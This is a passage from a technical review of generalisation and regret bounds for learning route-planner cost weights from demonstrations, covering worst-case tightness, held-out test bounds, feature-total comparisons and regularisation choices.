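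One long path may also contain many partly independent choices. In *On Certified Generalization in Structured Prediction*, Boll and Schnörr (2023) prove a bound that, like the one by London and colleagues, improves with both the size and the number of examples. They assume the data come from transforming independent random variables in a particular order, and they measure the resulting dependence with a matrix. They describe the work as a preliminary step towards using generative models in this way. To apply the bound to a route, we would need a realistic model of how one stretch of terrain affects the next.

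### Measurements of tightness

Few published studies compare bounds of this kind with measured error. The closest is a simulation by Fatemi and colleagues, in which a demonstrator with fixed hidden weights repeatedly chooses among 15 actions, whose features change at random from one problem to the next. The researchers trained on up to 300 demonstrations, tested on 1,000 new problems, and repeated the experiment ten times for each of three feature counts.

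| Features | Bound at 100 demonstrations | Bound at 300 demonstrations | Bound on the average at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.146 | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.446 | 0.149 | 0.066 |

We calculated the first two columns of bounds from the paper's formula, using its value of δ = 0.1, and the last column from d/(n + 1). The measured error, which the paper reports as curves, fell roughly in proportion to 1/n and was higher with more features. The incenter, which keeps the weights away from ties, had the lowest error in every case. A simple subgradient method that made only as many updates as there were demonstrations did about as well as the smallest consistent weights.

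Their claim that the bound is tight applies to the worst case. They construct a source of problems in which each demonstration confines the weights to a strip in a random direction. A learner that minimises a linear function of the weights then reaches a corner fixed by exactly d demonstrations, and its failure probability equals the binomial formula. They also show that no learner can improve on the rate d/n for every source. Neither result shows that the bound is close to the error on ordinary terrain.

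The theorem also requires a demonstrator who never departs from one linear cost function. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) relaxes this requirement by looking for weights whose best solution is at least as good as the demonstrated one in every component. If a demonstrator crosses 12 cells of grass where 8 would do, the shorter route counts as a success. When suitable weights exist, the failure probability is again of order d/n, up to logarithms. But the bound contains d times the logarithm of the number of solutions the planner might return. With ten features and as many as 8¹⁰⁰ routes, this term alone could require about 21,000 demonstrations for a failure probability of 0.1, ignoring constants. Kitaoka's experiments compare training losses, and the new loss did better than the usual one in 14 of 15 comparisons.

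Some structured bounds, such as McAllester's, are hard to compute because they require a search over all outputs. *Polynomial-Time Exact MAP Inference on Discrete Models with Global Dependencies* (2019) shows how to do this search exactly for certain graphs and losses. For one common loss, the running time grows with the fifth power of the number of variables in the output. The paper reports running times on newspaper sentences of up to 40 words, but no values of the bound.

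### What a loose bound is still good for

To bound the expected loss of a finished planner, it is enough to test it on maps kept out of training. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 independent test maps are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the expected per-step loss of fixed weights is at most 0.1 above the measured loss. This bound does not depend on the margin, the number of features or the training method. For a letter recogniser with an error of 0.20 on 5,500 independent test words, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.217, and for an error of 0.13 on 600 words it gives 0.18.

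We can use feature totals to compare a planner with the demonstrator when the true costs are unknown. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that if the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the planner's shortfall is at most the largest difference in any one feature total. For the grass route and the demonstrated road, this limit is 8, compared with 9.4 for the Euclidean distance that Abbeel and Ng used. The demonstrator must be optimal, and estimating the totals may take many demonstrations.

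Generalisation bounds are more useful before training, when there is no planner to test. Cortes and colleagues show that convex upper bounds on the margin losses in their theorem lead directly to many existing training methods, including structured support vector machines. This gives a reason to scale the margin with the path loss, since the resulting hinge loss is an upper bound on the path loss.

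A bound can also help in choosing how to regularise. *Structure Regularization for Structured Prediction* (2014) compares the usual penalty on the weights, of strength λ, with cutting each training example into α simpler pieces. The main term of its bound on overfitting is proportional to the square of the example's size, divided by λα. Doubling the number of pieces reduces this term as much as doubling the weight penalty. For a planner, cutting up the examples would mean training on short sections of a route, so it would learn less about choices that affect the whole route.

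The regret bound also depends on R/γ, and smoothing the path loss is one way to reduce it. On the road and grass map with the near-copy, smoothing raises γ from 0.1 to 0.86 and reduces the required number of demonstrations 110-fold. Ratliff and colleagues found in 2006 that smoothing helped, but only somewhat. The bound therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly but probably greatly overestimates its size.

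Comparing different bounds is riskier, because two valid bounds for the same method can support conflicting choices. With two features and a near-copy, the regret bound favours smoothing the loss, while d/(n + 1) is the same with or without smoothing. On separable maps with few features, d/(n + 1) is much smaller than the regret bound, so it is the better guide to how many demonstrations to collect.
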